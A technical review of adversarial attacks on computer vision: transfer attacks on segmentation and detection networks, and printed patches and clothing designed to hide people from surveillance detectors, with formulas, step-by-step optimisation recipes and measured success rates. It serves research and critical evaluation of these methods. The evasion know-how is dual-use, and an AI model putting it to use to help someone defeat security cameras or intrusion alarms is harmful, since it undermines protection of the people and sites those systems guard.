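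| Attack | Surrogate | DeepLabv3+, ResNet-101 | FCN, VGG | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 34.0 | 51.3 | 46.3 | 30.2 |
| PGD | 9.4 | 42.3 | 56.8 | 39.7 |
| Translation-invariant | 10.0 | 38.7 | 51.9 | 39.3 |
| Input diversity | 9.5 | 29.3 | 50.4 | 39.7 |
| Nesterov momentum | 8.6 | 26.1 | 42.5 | 32.8 |

Input diversity lowered DeepLabv3+'s score by 13 points more than PGD did, without adding noise. Momentum lowered it slightly more, but typically changed a pixel value by 5.8 levels, compared with 2.6 for PGD. Noise alone doesn't explain momentum's success against DeepLabv3+, because the one-step attack was even noisier and did much less damage. But against the FCN, the one-step attack beat PGD and came within four points of momentum, so noise may account for much of momentum's gain there. Combining all three methods reduced DeepLabv3+'s score to 20.1%.

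He and colleagues also computed perturbations on the smallest version of SAM, at 12/255, and found that they worked on two larger versions. The combined attack transferred less well than Nesterov momentum alone, though they support this result only with example images. They suspect that the attack's components suit convolutional networks better than transformers.

### TranSegPGD: choosing pixels for transfer

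Another approach changes how much each pixel counts. Jia, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *TranSegPGD*, begin like SegPGD, with extra weight on correctly classified pixels. In a second stage, they measure how far the surrogate's class probabilities for each pixel have moved from their original values:

$$D_i = \sum_c p'_{i,c}\,\log\frac{p'_{i,c}}{p_{i,c}}$$

where $p_{i,c}$ is the probability of class $c$ at pixel $i$ before the attack and $p'_{i,c}$ the probability during it. Pixels with an above-average $D_i$ get more weight. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of the true class from 0.9 to 0.4 at one pixel and from 0.9 to 0.01 at another. With two classes, the first scores 0.75 and the second 2.2. The second stage therefore favours a pixel that CosPGD would almost ignore.

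Jia and colleagues reason that networks perform poorly on inputs far from ordinary images, so pixels that have changed a lot should also fool other networks. But they measure the change in the surrogate's output, and a large change there may not occur in other networks.

TranSegPGD improved transfer only slightly. With 20 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255, perturbations made on a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone reduced the mIoU of a PSPNet with a ResNet-101 backbone to 36.9% using PGD, 36.8% using SegPGD and 34.6% using TranSegPGD. Momentum alone reduced it to 29.7%, and combining momentum with TranSegPGD's weights reduced it to 26.4%.

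With both methods, perturbations still transferred less well to transformers than to convolutional networks. Momentum perturbations from the same PSPNet lowered SegFormer's score from 77.2% to 43.6% and Segmenter's from 78.5% to 54.5%; both are transformers. TranSegPGD's weights lowered each score by only about one more point.

### EBAD: several surrogates with balanced weights

A perturbation that has to fool several networks at once can't depend on the peculiarities of one. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) presents EBAD, which runs PGD on a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses. The weights matter because detectors' losses have very different scales. For a targeted attack, YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, so PGD on an unweighted sum would mostly attack YOLOv3.

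EBAD sets the weight of surrogate $i$ to

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j}{N\,L_i}$$

where $L_i$ is its loss and $N$ the number of surrogates. With losses of 60 and 1, the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, and each surrogate contributes 30.5 to the total.

EBAD can then adjust the weights for a particular target. The attacker submits the attacked image, changes one weight at a time, recomputes the perturbation and keeps the change that lowers the target's loss most. This takes 5 to 20 queries, so the full method is black-box but doesn't rely on transfer alone.

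Cai and colleagues tried to make detectors label one object in each of 500 VOC images as a chosen class that was absent from the image. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts at 10/255, with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates.

| Weights | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | RetinaNet | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27.9 | 91.5 | 11.6 | 5.6 |
| Balanced | 71.1 | 85.7 | 30.9 | 12.2 |
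| Balanced, then adjusted with up to 5 queries | 86.0 | 96.9 | 53.2 | 29.0 |

Balancing more than doubled the success rate on both targets without any queries. Queries raised it further, partly because they allow extra attempts and the attack stops as soon as one succeeds. A fairer comparison for the last row is an earlier attack that also had five attempts and reached 22.6% on RetinaNet and 20.2% on DETR.

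Segmentation models have losses of similar size, so balancing the losses matters less and the number of surrogates matters more. On Cityscapes, a PSPNet with a ResNet-101 backbone scored 78.3% mIoU without an attack. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, PGD lowered this to 24.2% with one surrogate, 8.3% with two and 4.9% with six. Adding 20 queries to the six-surrogate attack lowered it to 1.6%. Dynamic scaling, an older method that varies the size of the image, reached 8.0% with a single surrogate, so strong transfer is also possible without extra networks.

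Targeted attacks depended much more on queries. Cai and colleagues tried to relabel the largest region of each street scene as one wrong class. Against the same PSPNet, the attack with five surrogates relabelled 23.9% of the region's pixels without queries and 69.1% after 20 queries.

Perturbations computed only on detectors had little effect on a segmenter, and those computed only on segmenters had almost none on a detector. Single perturbations computed on a mixture of two detectors and two segmenters succeeded 60% to 70% of the time on both tasks, at a perturbation size of 10/255. These attacks were targeted, so their failure to transfer across tasks doesn't contradict the loss of accuracy that Xie and colleagues measured when transferring perturbations between networks with a shared backbone.

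The choice of surrogates also affects how secure a target appears. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested all 3,540 ordered pairs of 60 networks that classify images as real or fake. An identical backbone helped transfer most for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data helped most for another. Some targets resisted perturbations from one surrogate but not from others, so a test with a single surrogate can miss a weakness.

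### Damaging features instead of outputs

A label-based loss makes the perturbation specific to the surrogate's task. Feature-level attacks avoid this by disrupting the output of an internal layer, on the assumption that networks for different tasks detect similar edges and textures in their earlier layers.

*Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that needs no labels. It lowers the standard deviation of the activations in a middle layer of an ordinary image classifier, which is similar to lowering a photograph's contrast so that objects are harder to see.

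Suppose a layer has activations of 8, 1 and 0, and a later unit detects an object by taking their weighted sum with weights of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which gives a score of 7.5. If the attack makes all three activations equal to their average of 3, the score falls to 0. More generally, Lu and colleagues show that a small step towards equal activations lowers any score whose weights are positively correlated with the activations, whatever the task.

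Attacking middle layers worked best. In early layers, the perturbation budget limited how much the attack could reduce the variation in activations, and in late layers the activations already varied little.

Dispersion reduction, using three classifiers as surrogates and a perturbation limit of 16/255, reduced five detectors to an average of 12.8% mAP and two segmenters to 20.0% mIoU, compared with 16.7% and 25.9% for the best earlier attacks. Those attacks were already strong, as plain PGD, run for 100 steps on a VGG16 classifier, reduced a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone to 4.9% mAP on COCO. Gurbaxani and Mishra's failure to transfer perturbations from classifiers to detectors a year earlier therefore reflects the weakness of their attacks more than the robustness of detectors.

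Lu and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, with 100 images per dataset. They treated the service's answers for the original images as correct, so its score without an attack was 100%. Their method, using perturbations computed on VGG16, reduced the service's accuracy at naming the main content of an image to 23%, its object-detection mAP to 32.9% and its word recognition to 4.1%. The momentum method reduced them to 41%, 42.6% and 15.9%. The test was an early demonstration that perturbations from a public classifier could disrupt a commercial system, but it is too old to show how the service would perform now.

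Feature-level attacks also work on transformers. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation*, exploit the tendency of attention to make the features at different locations more alike in deeper layers. Their attack speeds this up by reducing

$$r(z) = \lVert z - \mathbf{1}z_0^{\top}\rVert_F$$

where each row of $z$ holds the features of one location, $z_0$ is the average row, and $\mathbf{1}z_0^{\top}$ repeats that average for every location. The measure is zero when all locations have identical features, which leaves later layers no way to tell them apart.

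Perturbations made on a small transformer classifier with a budget of 16/255 reduced DETR from 44.0% to 14.8% mAP on COCO and SegFormer from 78.6% to 30.2% mIoU on Cityscapes. Transferred attacks can therefore work against transformers, although this budget was twice the usual one. Gao and colleagues compared their method with others only on classifiers, so the cross-task results don't show how much the new loss contributed.

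### SegTrans: breaking up the context

Segmenters rely on context, so if a perturbation disrupts the features of a motorcycle, the network may still use the rider above it to label the motorcycle's pixels correctly. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *SegTrans* that this use of context weakens transferred perturbations. They also argue that each network focuses on different parts of an image, so a perturbation computed on the whole image is fitted too closely to the parts the surrogate focuses on.

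SegTrans therefore computes the perturbation from scattered fragments:

1. Divide the image, with the current perturbation added, into 16 equal grid cells.
2. Keep one randomly placed rectangle in each cell and set the rest to black. In the experiments, the rectangles were squares 32 pixels wide.
3. Make five such copies, each with different rectangles.
4. Run the surrogate on every copy and accumulate the gradients of the cross-entropy loss.
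5. Update the perturbation, clip it to the budget and repeat for ten iterations.

The attack raises

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{5} L_{\text{CE}}\big(f((x+\delta)\odot m_j),\,y\big)$$

where $f$ is the surrogate, $y$ is the correct label map, $m_j$ is 1 at the pixels kept in copy $j$ and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. In a 512-by-512 image, each copy shows only a sixteenth of the picture. Hidden pixels get no gradient from that copy, but new rectangles in later copies and iterations gradually cover most of the image.

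Song and colleagues found that their attack did more damage when they removed the background around objects, which fits the idea that context helps a segmenter recover. But the network may also be easier to fool because an image without its background is unusual. SegTrans is also an extreme form of input diversity, so its success doesn't establish that breaking up context causes the improvement. They did rule out the black areas as the cause, since a perturbation computed from an entirely black image lowered mIoU by only 2.8 points, about the same as random noise.

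### How large is SegTrans's advantage?

The main comparison used an FCN with a ResNet-50 backbone as the surrogate and a DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone as the target, on VOC at 8/255. The target's mIoU without an attack was 75.6%. Song and colleagues define "success rate" as the number of mIoU points lost, while He and colleagues define it as the share of the original mIoU lost. A loss of 62.6 points is a success rate of 62.6% by the first definition and 83% by the second.

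| Attack | mIoU points lost | PSNR (dB) | Typical change per value (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 37.9 | 37.7 | 3.3 |
| EBAD | 49.9 | 37.7 | 3.3 |
| Momentum | 51.1 | 32.2 | 6.2 |
| SegTrans | 62.6 | 30.6 | 7.5 |

All four attacks had the same perturbation budget, but SegTrans used nearly all of it while PGD and EBAD used less than half, so SegTrans's noise is more visible than theirs. Momentum is a fairer comparison, and SegTrans outperformed it by 11.5 points.

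Another experiment by Song and colleagues allows a rough comparison at similar noise levels. At 4/255, where the typical change can't exceed 4 levels, SegTrans removed about 48 points on average over three surrogates. At 8/255, with the same surrogates and target, PGD removed 38 points on average and EBAD removed 47. SegTrans still clearly beat PGD, but its lead over EBAD shrank to about one point. SegTrans needs less computation than EBAD, processing nearly twice as many images per second.

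The text reports a success rate above 50% across all 288 combinations of surrogate, target and dataset, but 128 of the listed results are below 50. Some of these are unavoidable, because a network that starts at 53% can lose at most 53 points, but others are real weaknesses. The next table shows how many points the same DeepLabV3+ target loses on VOC with each surrogate.

| Surrogate | MobileNet backbone | ResNet-50 backbone | ResNet-101 backbone |
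|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 35.0 | 62.6 | 73.6 |
| PSPNet | 33.7 | 58.1 | 59.6 |
| DeepLabV1 | 38.1 | 61.5 | 73.3 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 25.0 | 58.8 | 70.5 (white-box) |

Changing the FCN surrogate's backbone from MobileNet to ResNet-101 more than doubled the damage, although Song and colleagues write that the choice of surrogate hardly matters. The weakest attack in the table came from a surrogate with the target's own architecture but a MobileNet backbone. SegTrans therefore still depends heavily on the surrogate having a backbone similar to the target's. All the networks tested were convolutional, so the study doesn't show whether the method works against transformers.

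SegTrans's lead over other attacks also varied. On Cityscapes, with DeepLabV1 as the surrogate, SegTrans lowered DeepLabV3+'s score by 54.1 points, and an attack that weights pixels by the network's uncertainty lowered it by 53.7. On VOC, the results for the uncertainty-weighted attack and for dynamic scaling are identical to two decimal places for all three surrogates, which suggests a copying error.

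The reported speed of SegTrans is also puzzling. According to the text, its speed is within 6% of PGD's, but in the measurements on VOC it is 18% slower. Even an 18% slowdown is surprisingly small for an attack that processes five copies of the image at each iteration.

### Recent attacks on detectors

*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports strong transfer of image-wide perturbations from YOLOv8x, a large one-stage detector. On VOC images, the perturbations succeeded 80% of the time against Faster R-CNN, 84% against RetinaNet and 74% against a detector based on the Swin transformer. DAG, the attack used for comparison, succeeded 16% of the time, but it is a weak baseline for transfer because it stops as soon as it has fooled the surrogate.

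Much of the work from 2026 concerns adversarial patches, which often transfer better from one detector to another than in the reverse direction. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of pedestrian detectors, patches computed on YOLO models succeeded 4% to 30% of the time against Faster R-CNN and 16% to 62% of the time against Deformable DETR, a transformer detector. Patches computed on Deformable DETR succeeded about 74% of the time against YOLO models. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design may do better by computing patches on a transformer. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that patches transferred successfully between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN in both directions, so the method used to compute the patch can matter as much as the pair of detectors.

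Some detectors combine images from an ordinary camera and an infrared one, and *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) attacks the way they match the two images. A patch computed on a visible-infrared version of YOLOv8 succeeded 89% of the time on that model. On two other visible-infrared detectors, C2Former and COMO, it succeeded 91% and 59% of the time.

Shared components also help attacks transfer between trackers. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) studied transformer trackers that carry information about each object from frame to frame. Perturbations transferred best between trackers that relied on similar detectors or had similar memory modules. MOTRv2, which uses a separate detector to help locate objects, was the best general-purpose surrogate, but disrupting the trackers with the most complex memory required a surrogate with similar memory.

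## Printed patches and clothing in video surveillance

Most of the perturbations described so far change every pixel of an image by a few intensity levels. To add one to a surveillance video, an attacker has to intercept the footage between the camera and the detector, for example by breaking into the network that carries it. Someone with that access could also replay old footage of an empty corridor, which requires no knowledge of the detector.

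A person standing in front of the camera controls much less. They can't change the pixels that show the wall behind them, and printing and filming would erase a change of 8 levels on their clothes. They need an adversarial patch on something they can carry or wear. Like a universal perturbation, the patch has to work in scenes the attacker has never photographed, and it has to keep working when the distance, angle and light change.

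### A printed board that hides the person holding it

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) introduced the first printed patch against person detection. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike, while people differ in clothing, build and pose and have no fixed spot for a patch.

The target was YOLOv2, which scores each candidate box for objectness and class, as YOLOv3 does. The attack starts from a square of random pixels and repeats four steps:

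1. Run YOLOv2 on ordinary photographs of pedestrians to find the people in them.
2. Paste the current patch onto each person, after rotating it by up to 20 degrees either way, rescaling it, changing its brightness and contrast, and adding noise, all at random.
3. Run YOLOv2 on the altered photographs and note the highest objectness score in each.
4. Change the patch's pixel values in the direction that lowers this score, leaving the detector's weights alone.

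The second step is an example of expectation over transformation, which means averaging the attack's loss over many simulated views. The full objective is

$$\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\max_i\,o_i\big(A(x,P,t)\big)\Big]+\alpha L_{\text{nps}}(P)+\beta L_{\text{tv}}(P)$$

where $P$ is the patch, $x$ a photograph, $t$ a random set of transformations, and $A(x,P,t)$ the photograph with the transformed patch pasted in. The objectness score of candidate $i$ is $o_i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over photographs and transformations. The last two terms are penalties with fixed weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

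Suppose one pattern lowers a person's detection score to 0.05 when seen upright but leaves it at 0.8 when tilted, while another gives a score of 0.3 in both positions. The averages are 0.43 and 0.3, so an attack that minimizes the average score selects the second pattern. With a detection threshold of 0.4, the second pattern hides the person in both views, while the first works only in the upright view.

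The first penalty, the non-printability score, keeps the patch close to colours that a printer can reproduce:

$$L_{\text{nps}}=\sum_{p\in P}\min_{c\in C}|p-c|$$

Here $C$ is the set of printable colours. If a printer could produce only the grey levels 40, 120 and 200, a pixel at 190 would add 10 to the penalty and a pixel at 255 would add 55. The attack can still use an unprintable colour if the gain against the detector outweighs the penalty.

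The second penalty, total variation, favours smooth patterns:

$$L_{\text{tv}}=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{d_{ij}^2+r_{ij}^2}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ and $r_{ij}$ are the differences between a pixel and its neighbours below and to the right. If these are 3 and 4 levels, the pixel adds 5 to the penalty, and a flat area adds nothing. Without this term the attack tends to produce fine-grained noise. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a detector may not pick up such noise well in a physical setting.

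Thys and colleagues compared three goals for the patch on test photographs from the Inria pedestrian dataset. The table gives the percentage of people that YOLOv2 still detected.

| Patch | People found (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 87.1 |
| Lowers the "person" score | 77.6 |
| Lowers the product of both scores | 39.3 |
| Lowers the objectness score | 26.5 |

The first figure is 100% by definition, because the detector's own boxes on the unaltered photographs served as the ground truth. Attacking the class score tended to make the detector label the person as something else. One patch came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector then scored "teddy bear" higher than "person".

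All these figures come from patches that software pasted into photographs. Thys and colleagues also printed a patch about 40 cm square and filmed people holding it. They report that it worked "quite well" if held in the right position, but they didn't measure its success rate. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

### From a board to clothing

A board stays flat, but a shirt wrinkles whenever its wearer moves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, added these wrinkles to the simulated views. They filmed a moving person in a T-shirt printed with a checkerboard and used the corners of the squares as markers. For pairs of video frames, they then fitted a thin plate spline, a standard formula for smooth bending:

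$$\Delta(\mathbf{p})=a_0+a_1\phi+a_2\psi+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,U\big(\lVert\hat{\mathbf{p}}_i-\mathbf{p}\rVert\big),\qquad U(r)=r^2\log r$$

$\Delta$ is the distance that the point $\mathbf{p}=(\phi,\psi)$ moves horizontally or vertically, with a separate formula for each direction. The first three terms shift, stretch and slant the whole pattern, and the sum adds local bending around the $n$ markers $\hat{\mathbf{p}}_i$. The constants $a$ and $c$ are fitted so that each marker lands at its observed position in the second frame.

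Instead of using the printability penalty, they measured how printing changed colours. They compared 960 colour cells in a digital palette with the same cells printed on a T-shirt, then fitted a function that predicts the printed colour from the digital one.

The physical test used 24 videos of two or three people walking, one of them wearing the shirt. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the attack succeeded.

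| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2, indoors | YOLOv2, outdoors | YOLOv2, new places and people | Faster R-CNN, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch by the method of Thys and colleagues | 19 | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| New method without the cloth model | 39 | 36 | 34 | 26 |
| New method with the cloth model | 64 | 47 | 59 | 47 |

Across all scenes, the finished shirt succeeded against YOLOv2 in 57% of frames. The detection threshold was 0.7, so a wearer detected with 0.6 confidence counted as hidden. An operator using a lower threshold would catch some of these wearers but would also get more false alarms.

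The shirt worked well up to 4 metres from the camera and 20 degrees off centre. Its success rate dropped sharply at 30 degrees, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. When the wearer sat down, the success rate fell to 32% because more of the print was hidden. In digital tests, a pattern computed for one of the two detectors fooled the other only 10% to 13% of the time.

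A camera to one side captures only a distorted piece of the patch. Covering the garment with copies doesn't solve this, because the camera then captures pieces of several copies. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced AdvTexture, a texture designed so that any piece should fool a detector on its own.

They first trained a fully convolutional generator network that turns random numbers into effective patches. Because convolutions treat every position alike, a larger block of numbers gives a larger piece of cloth. They then optimised one small block as if its opposite edges were joined, using a window from a random place in the block at each step, often across a join. Copies of the block laid side by side therefore produce a continuous texture.

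Hu and colleagues had the cloth made into T-shirts, skirts and dresses. Three people wearing the clothes turned slowly in front of a camera 2 metres away, once in a laboratory and once on a brick walkway. The clothes significantly lowered the performance of several detectors.

Later work designed garments using simulations of the whole body. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) optimised a pattern resembling ordinary camouflage on a three-dimensional figure, but the pattern worked poorly against some detectors that were not used in the optimisation.

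Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, dropped the requirement that the pattern look natural and covered a shirt and trousers with it. While computing the pattern, they shifted it slightly at every step to make it less sensitive to small tailoring errors and differences in body shape. When two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle 4 metres from the camera, an undefended Faster R-CNN with a threshold of 0.5 missed them in 96% of frames.

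That is about twice the success rate of the 2019 T-shirt against the same type of detector. Much of the gain probably comes from covering the body on all sides, since Zhang and colleagues found that even modestly larger patches made attacks stronger. The patterns on both garments were computed with full access to the detector they were tested against.

### Overhead cameras and newer detectors

Most of these tests placed the camera at about chest height and a few metres away, but surveillance cameras are usually higher and farther away. *AdvSerial*, from July 2026, presents a clothing pattern for such views, computed partly on rendered people in front of roadside camera footage.

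It also tries to keep the wearer hidden over many consecutive frames. For each frame $t$ in a short rendered sequence, the attack computes a score $\hat S_t$, close to 1 if the detector misses the person and close to 0 if it finds them. It then raises a weighted average of these scores, with the weights

$$w_t=\alpha^{T-t}\,(1+\lambda R_t),\qquad R_1=0,\quad R_t=\hat S_{t-1}\,(1+R_{t-1})$$

where $T$ is the number of frames, $R_t$ measures the run of missed frames just before frame $t$, $\alpha$ controls how much earlier frames count, and $\lambda$ sets the reward for long runs. If the detector has missed the person in the first three frames, $R_4$ is 3 and the bracket equals $1+3\lambda$. If it found them in the third frame, $R_4$ falls to 0 and the bracket is 1. Being found again after a long run is therefore much more costly to the attack than being found after a short one.

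The pattern repeats across the garment, and visible seams between copies would make it easier to notice and filter out. To hide the seams, the attack cuts overlapping copies along an irregular line where their pixels nearly match, preferably through parts of the pattern where small changes hardly affect the detector.

The next table compares patterns computed for YOLOv2 by testing them digitally on newer, small YOLO models. It gives recall, the percentage of people the models found. AdvReal is another recent clothing pattern.

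| Pattern | YOLOv8n | YOLOv10n | YOLOv12n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 92.0 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| T-shirt of Xu and colleagues | 95.6 | 92.8 | 97.1 |
| Texture of Hu and colleagues | 97.0 | 94.6 | 97.1 |
| AdvReal | 82.9 | 85.9 | 92.6 |
| *AdvSerial* | 63.8 | 67.1 | 92.4 |

The older patterns barely affect the newer detectors. AdvSerial hides about a third of people from YOLOv8n and YOLOv10n, but does no better than AdvReal against YOLOv12n. The comparison favours AdvSerial, because the digital test scenes use the same kind of roadside background as its training scenes, while the rival patterns are the ones their designers originally released.

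The old method can still work even when an old pattern fails. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, the April 2026 study behind the TriPatch patch, also tested the 2019 method, apparently computing a new patch for each detector. This reduced YOLOv8's mAP on Inria photographs to 16.2%, counting its normal output as 100%. An attacker who has the weights of a current detector can therefore still greatly reduce its accuracy with a seven-year-old technique, though someone who downloads an old pattern probably can't.

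### What the 2026 patterns did in front of a real camera

For its physical tests, *AdvSerial* used a commercial surveillance camera, mounted 3 metres high indoors and 5 metres high outdoors. Ten videos, half of them indoors, show people standing, turning, swinging their arms, walking, running and sneaking. YOLOv5n, the detector used to compute the pattern, missed the person wearing it in 392 of 525 images, or about 75%. It detected people in ordinary clothes almost every time.

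YOLOv5n found the wearer 9% of the time when they were standing, 36% when they were walking and 16% when they were running. The study attributes the higher rate for walking to limbs that cover the pattern and expose the shape of the body, but that explanation fits poorly with the lower rate for running.

AdvTexture did about as well when people stood still, with 8% detected, but much worse when they walked, with 53% detected. If this test used the released version computed for YOLOv2, as the digital tests did, AdvTexture was being compared with a pattern made for the detector in use.

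The simulated and physical results also differ for views from behind. AdvSerial succeeded at least 95% of the time in simulation, but the versions for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 failed almost completely at some rear angles when tested with a real camera.

The study recommends mounting cameras to look down at more than 45 degrees, because the head and shoulders then hide part of the pattern. In its own simulation, however, attack success stayed near 100% up to 60 degrees and fell to its low of 57% only when the camera was almost directly overhead. A separate simulation at 60 degrees gave much lower success, between 29% and 46% in sunshine. Success rose to between 54% and 79% on a clear night, but in those conditions the detector missed 31% of people even without an attack.

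TriPatch is a printed square rather than a garment. Its loss combines three parts, for the detector's confidence, the position of its boxes and NMS. The third part is

$$L_{\text{nms}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}}\log\!\big(1+e^{\,\mathrm{IoU}(B_i,B_j)-\tau}\big)\,c_i\,c_j$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ contains pairs of the most confident boxes $B$, $c$ is a box's confidence and $\tau$ is the overlap threshold of NMS. The stated purpose is to make the boxes delete one another. But lowering this loss pushes boxes apart, which helps them survive NMS, and NMS always keeps the most confident box of a cluster anyway. The term probably helps mainly by lowering confidence, which also reduces the loss.

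In digital tests, TriPatch reduced mAP to 7.4% for YOLOv8 and 28.4% for Faster R-CNN, compared with 16.2% and 39.4% for the 2019 method. The physical measurements covered only distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and angles up to 30 degrees. A distance of 1.5 metres is closer to that of a door camera, although *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* calls it typical of far-range surveillance. At 5 metres, the same 24 cm patch would cover less than a tenth as many pixels as at 1.5 metres.

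The table shows how much physical testing lies behind each pattern.

| Study | Wearers | Places | Distance | Footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | one per video | indoors, outdoors, and places not used in training | varied | 24 videos |
| Hu and colleagues | 3 | laboratory, brick walkway | 2 m | 192 frames per garment |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | not given | 4 m in the main test | turning videos |
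| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* | not given | offices, corridors and cluttered places | 0.5–1.5 m | 20 trials in each of 9 positions |
| *AdvSerial* | not given | indoors and outdoors | 3–30 m | 10 videos; 525 images |

With so few people and places tested, the success rates are weak evidence of how a pattern would work for a different wearer on a different street. Larger tests are expensive, and they are hard to repeat exactly because no two people walk alike. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) makes its tests easier to repeat by showing the patches on a flat screen. This allows a fairer comparison between patches but leaves out the folds that made the 2019 patch fail on a T-shirt.

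### Cameras that also see infrared

At night, many surveillance systems use a thermal camera or combine one with an ordinary camera. A thermal camera records heat, so a printed pattern affects its image only by changing how warm the surface looks. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) lists small bulbs, heating elements and special stickers among the ways attackers have tried to do this. Some recent clothing looks harmless to both cameras until the wearer switches on elements built into it. Another approach uses colours that absorb different amounts of infrared, so that one printed pattern can affect both images.

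*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (September 2026) describes CamoShift, an attack whose patch imitates rust, dried mud or another natural texture. A small network predicts how the patch would look in infrared. The attack then exploits the detector's assumption that an object appears at the same place in the visible and infrared images. It erases the object from the infrared image, fills the gap with invented background, and pastes the object back up to 12, 24 or 48 pixels away, depending on the object's size.

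On LLVIP, a dataset of pedestrians in poor light, CamoShift lowered the mAP of the COMO detector from 92.8% to 25.6%. All the reported tests were digital, using four image datasets, and none involved wearers or physical scenes.

A person in front of the cameras couldn't carry out the main step, because a patch can't shift where the wearer's body heat appears in the infrared image. According to the study, such offsets occur anyway when the two cameras differ in exposure time or frame rate. Even if they do, the attacker can't choose the offset. On a dataset of vehicles filmed from drones, the camouflaged patch succeeded against COMO 44% of the time without the shift and 60% with it. The lower figure is closer to what a printed patch might achieve, although it still relies on a predicted infrared image.

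### What a missed person means

*Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) describes person detection as a way to notice trespassers in high-security zones. An intrusion alarm may need only one good detection, so an intruder has to stay hidden in nearly every frame. If frames were independent, a shirt that works in 57% of them would hide its wearer for ten frames in a row only 0.4% of the time, and clothes that work in 96% would do so 66% of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the detector's misses come in longer runs than this, but an intruder can still be detected even when the clothing has a high success rate per frame.

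*AdvSerial* measured runs of consecutive missed frames at a simulated road junction. With YOLOv2, the longest run was typically about 11 frames, and about 29 at most. These runs would last 0.4 and 1.2 seconds at 25 frames per second, the rate of the camera in the paper's physical tests. An alarm triggered by the first detection would probably still go off, but one that requires several seconds of continuous detection might not.

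The pattern's effect on tracking depends on the software. With DeepSORT, a tracker that relies on a detector's boxes, the longest gap grew from 10 frames to 74, or about three seconds. It stayed at 13 with QDTrack, which draws more on earlier frames. The pattern hardly affected SiamRPN++, which follows a person by appearance and needs no detector once it has started.

In a system that counts people, one hidden person lowers the total by one, which rarely matters unless many people wear the pattern. But a missed detection matters more in software that police or shop owners use to look for a person in recorded video. The software searches an index of earlier detections, so it won't find someone the detector missed. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* warns that the detector's errors carry over into indexing and video summaries. Anyone who watches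 the recording can still see the wearer, usually in very conspicuous clothes.

Dela Cruz and colleagues point out that, besides hiding people, attacks can distract operators with false detections or corrupt a track so that one person's movements are attached to another's identity. They therefore argue that tests should measure what happens to identities over time as well as detections per frame.

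A fixed camera is in some ways easier to attack than a moving one, because the background and likely walking routes stay the same and the attacker can prepare for them. Thys and colleagues note that footage of one location is enough to compute a patch for it, and presume that this patch would work better there than a general one. The static false scene of Metzen and colleagues also relied on an unchanging background, but it needed access to the video stream.

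Patches can also stay in the scene. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a patch that made a detector miss every object in an image without covering any of them, lowering YOLO's mAP from 65.7% to 0.02%. Other researchers used screens that switch between patches as the camera's viewpoint changes.

A fixed camera films a person for longer than a camera on a vehicle or drone does. It may record hundreds of frames of someone crossing a yard, from several distances and angles. A simple motion sensor can also detect them without recognising them as a person, which is harder from a vehicle or drone because the whole view is moving.

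### Worn as protection, and covered by the AI Act

The same patterns appeal to people who don't want machines to track them in public. The Italian fashion label Cap_able sells knitwear with patterns meant to make detectors mistake the wearer for an animal. The tests above suggest that such clothes are unreliable protection, since a wearer rarely knows which detector a camera uses and can't tell whether the pattern worked.

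None of the experiments above tested a surveillance system in use, and none of these studies documents an intruder using such a pattern against one.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to "adversarial examples", which the article describes as inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

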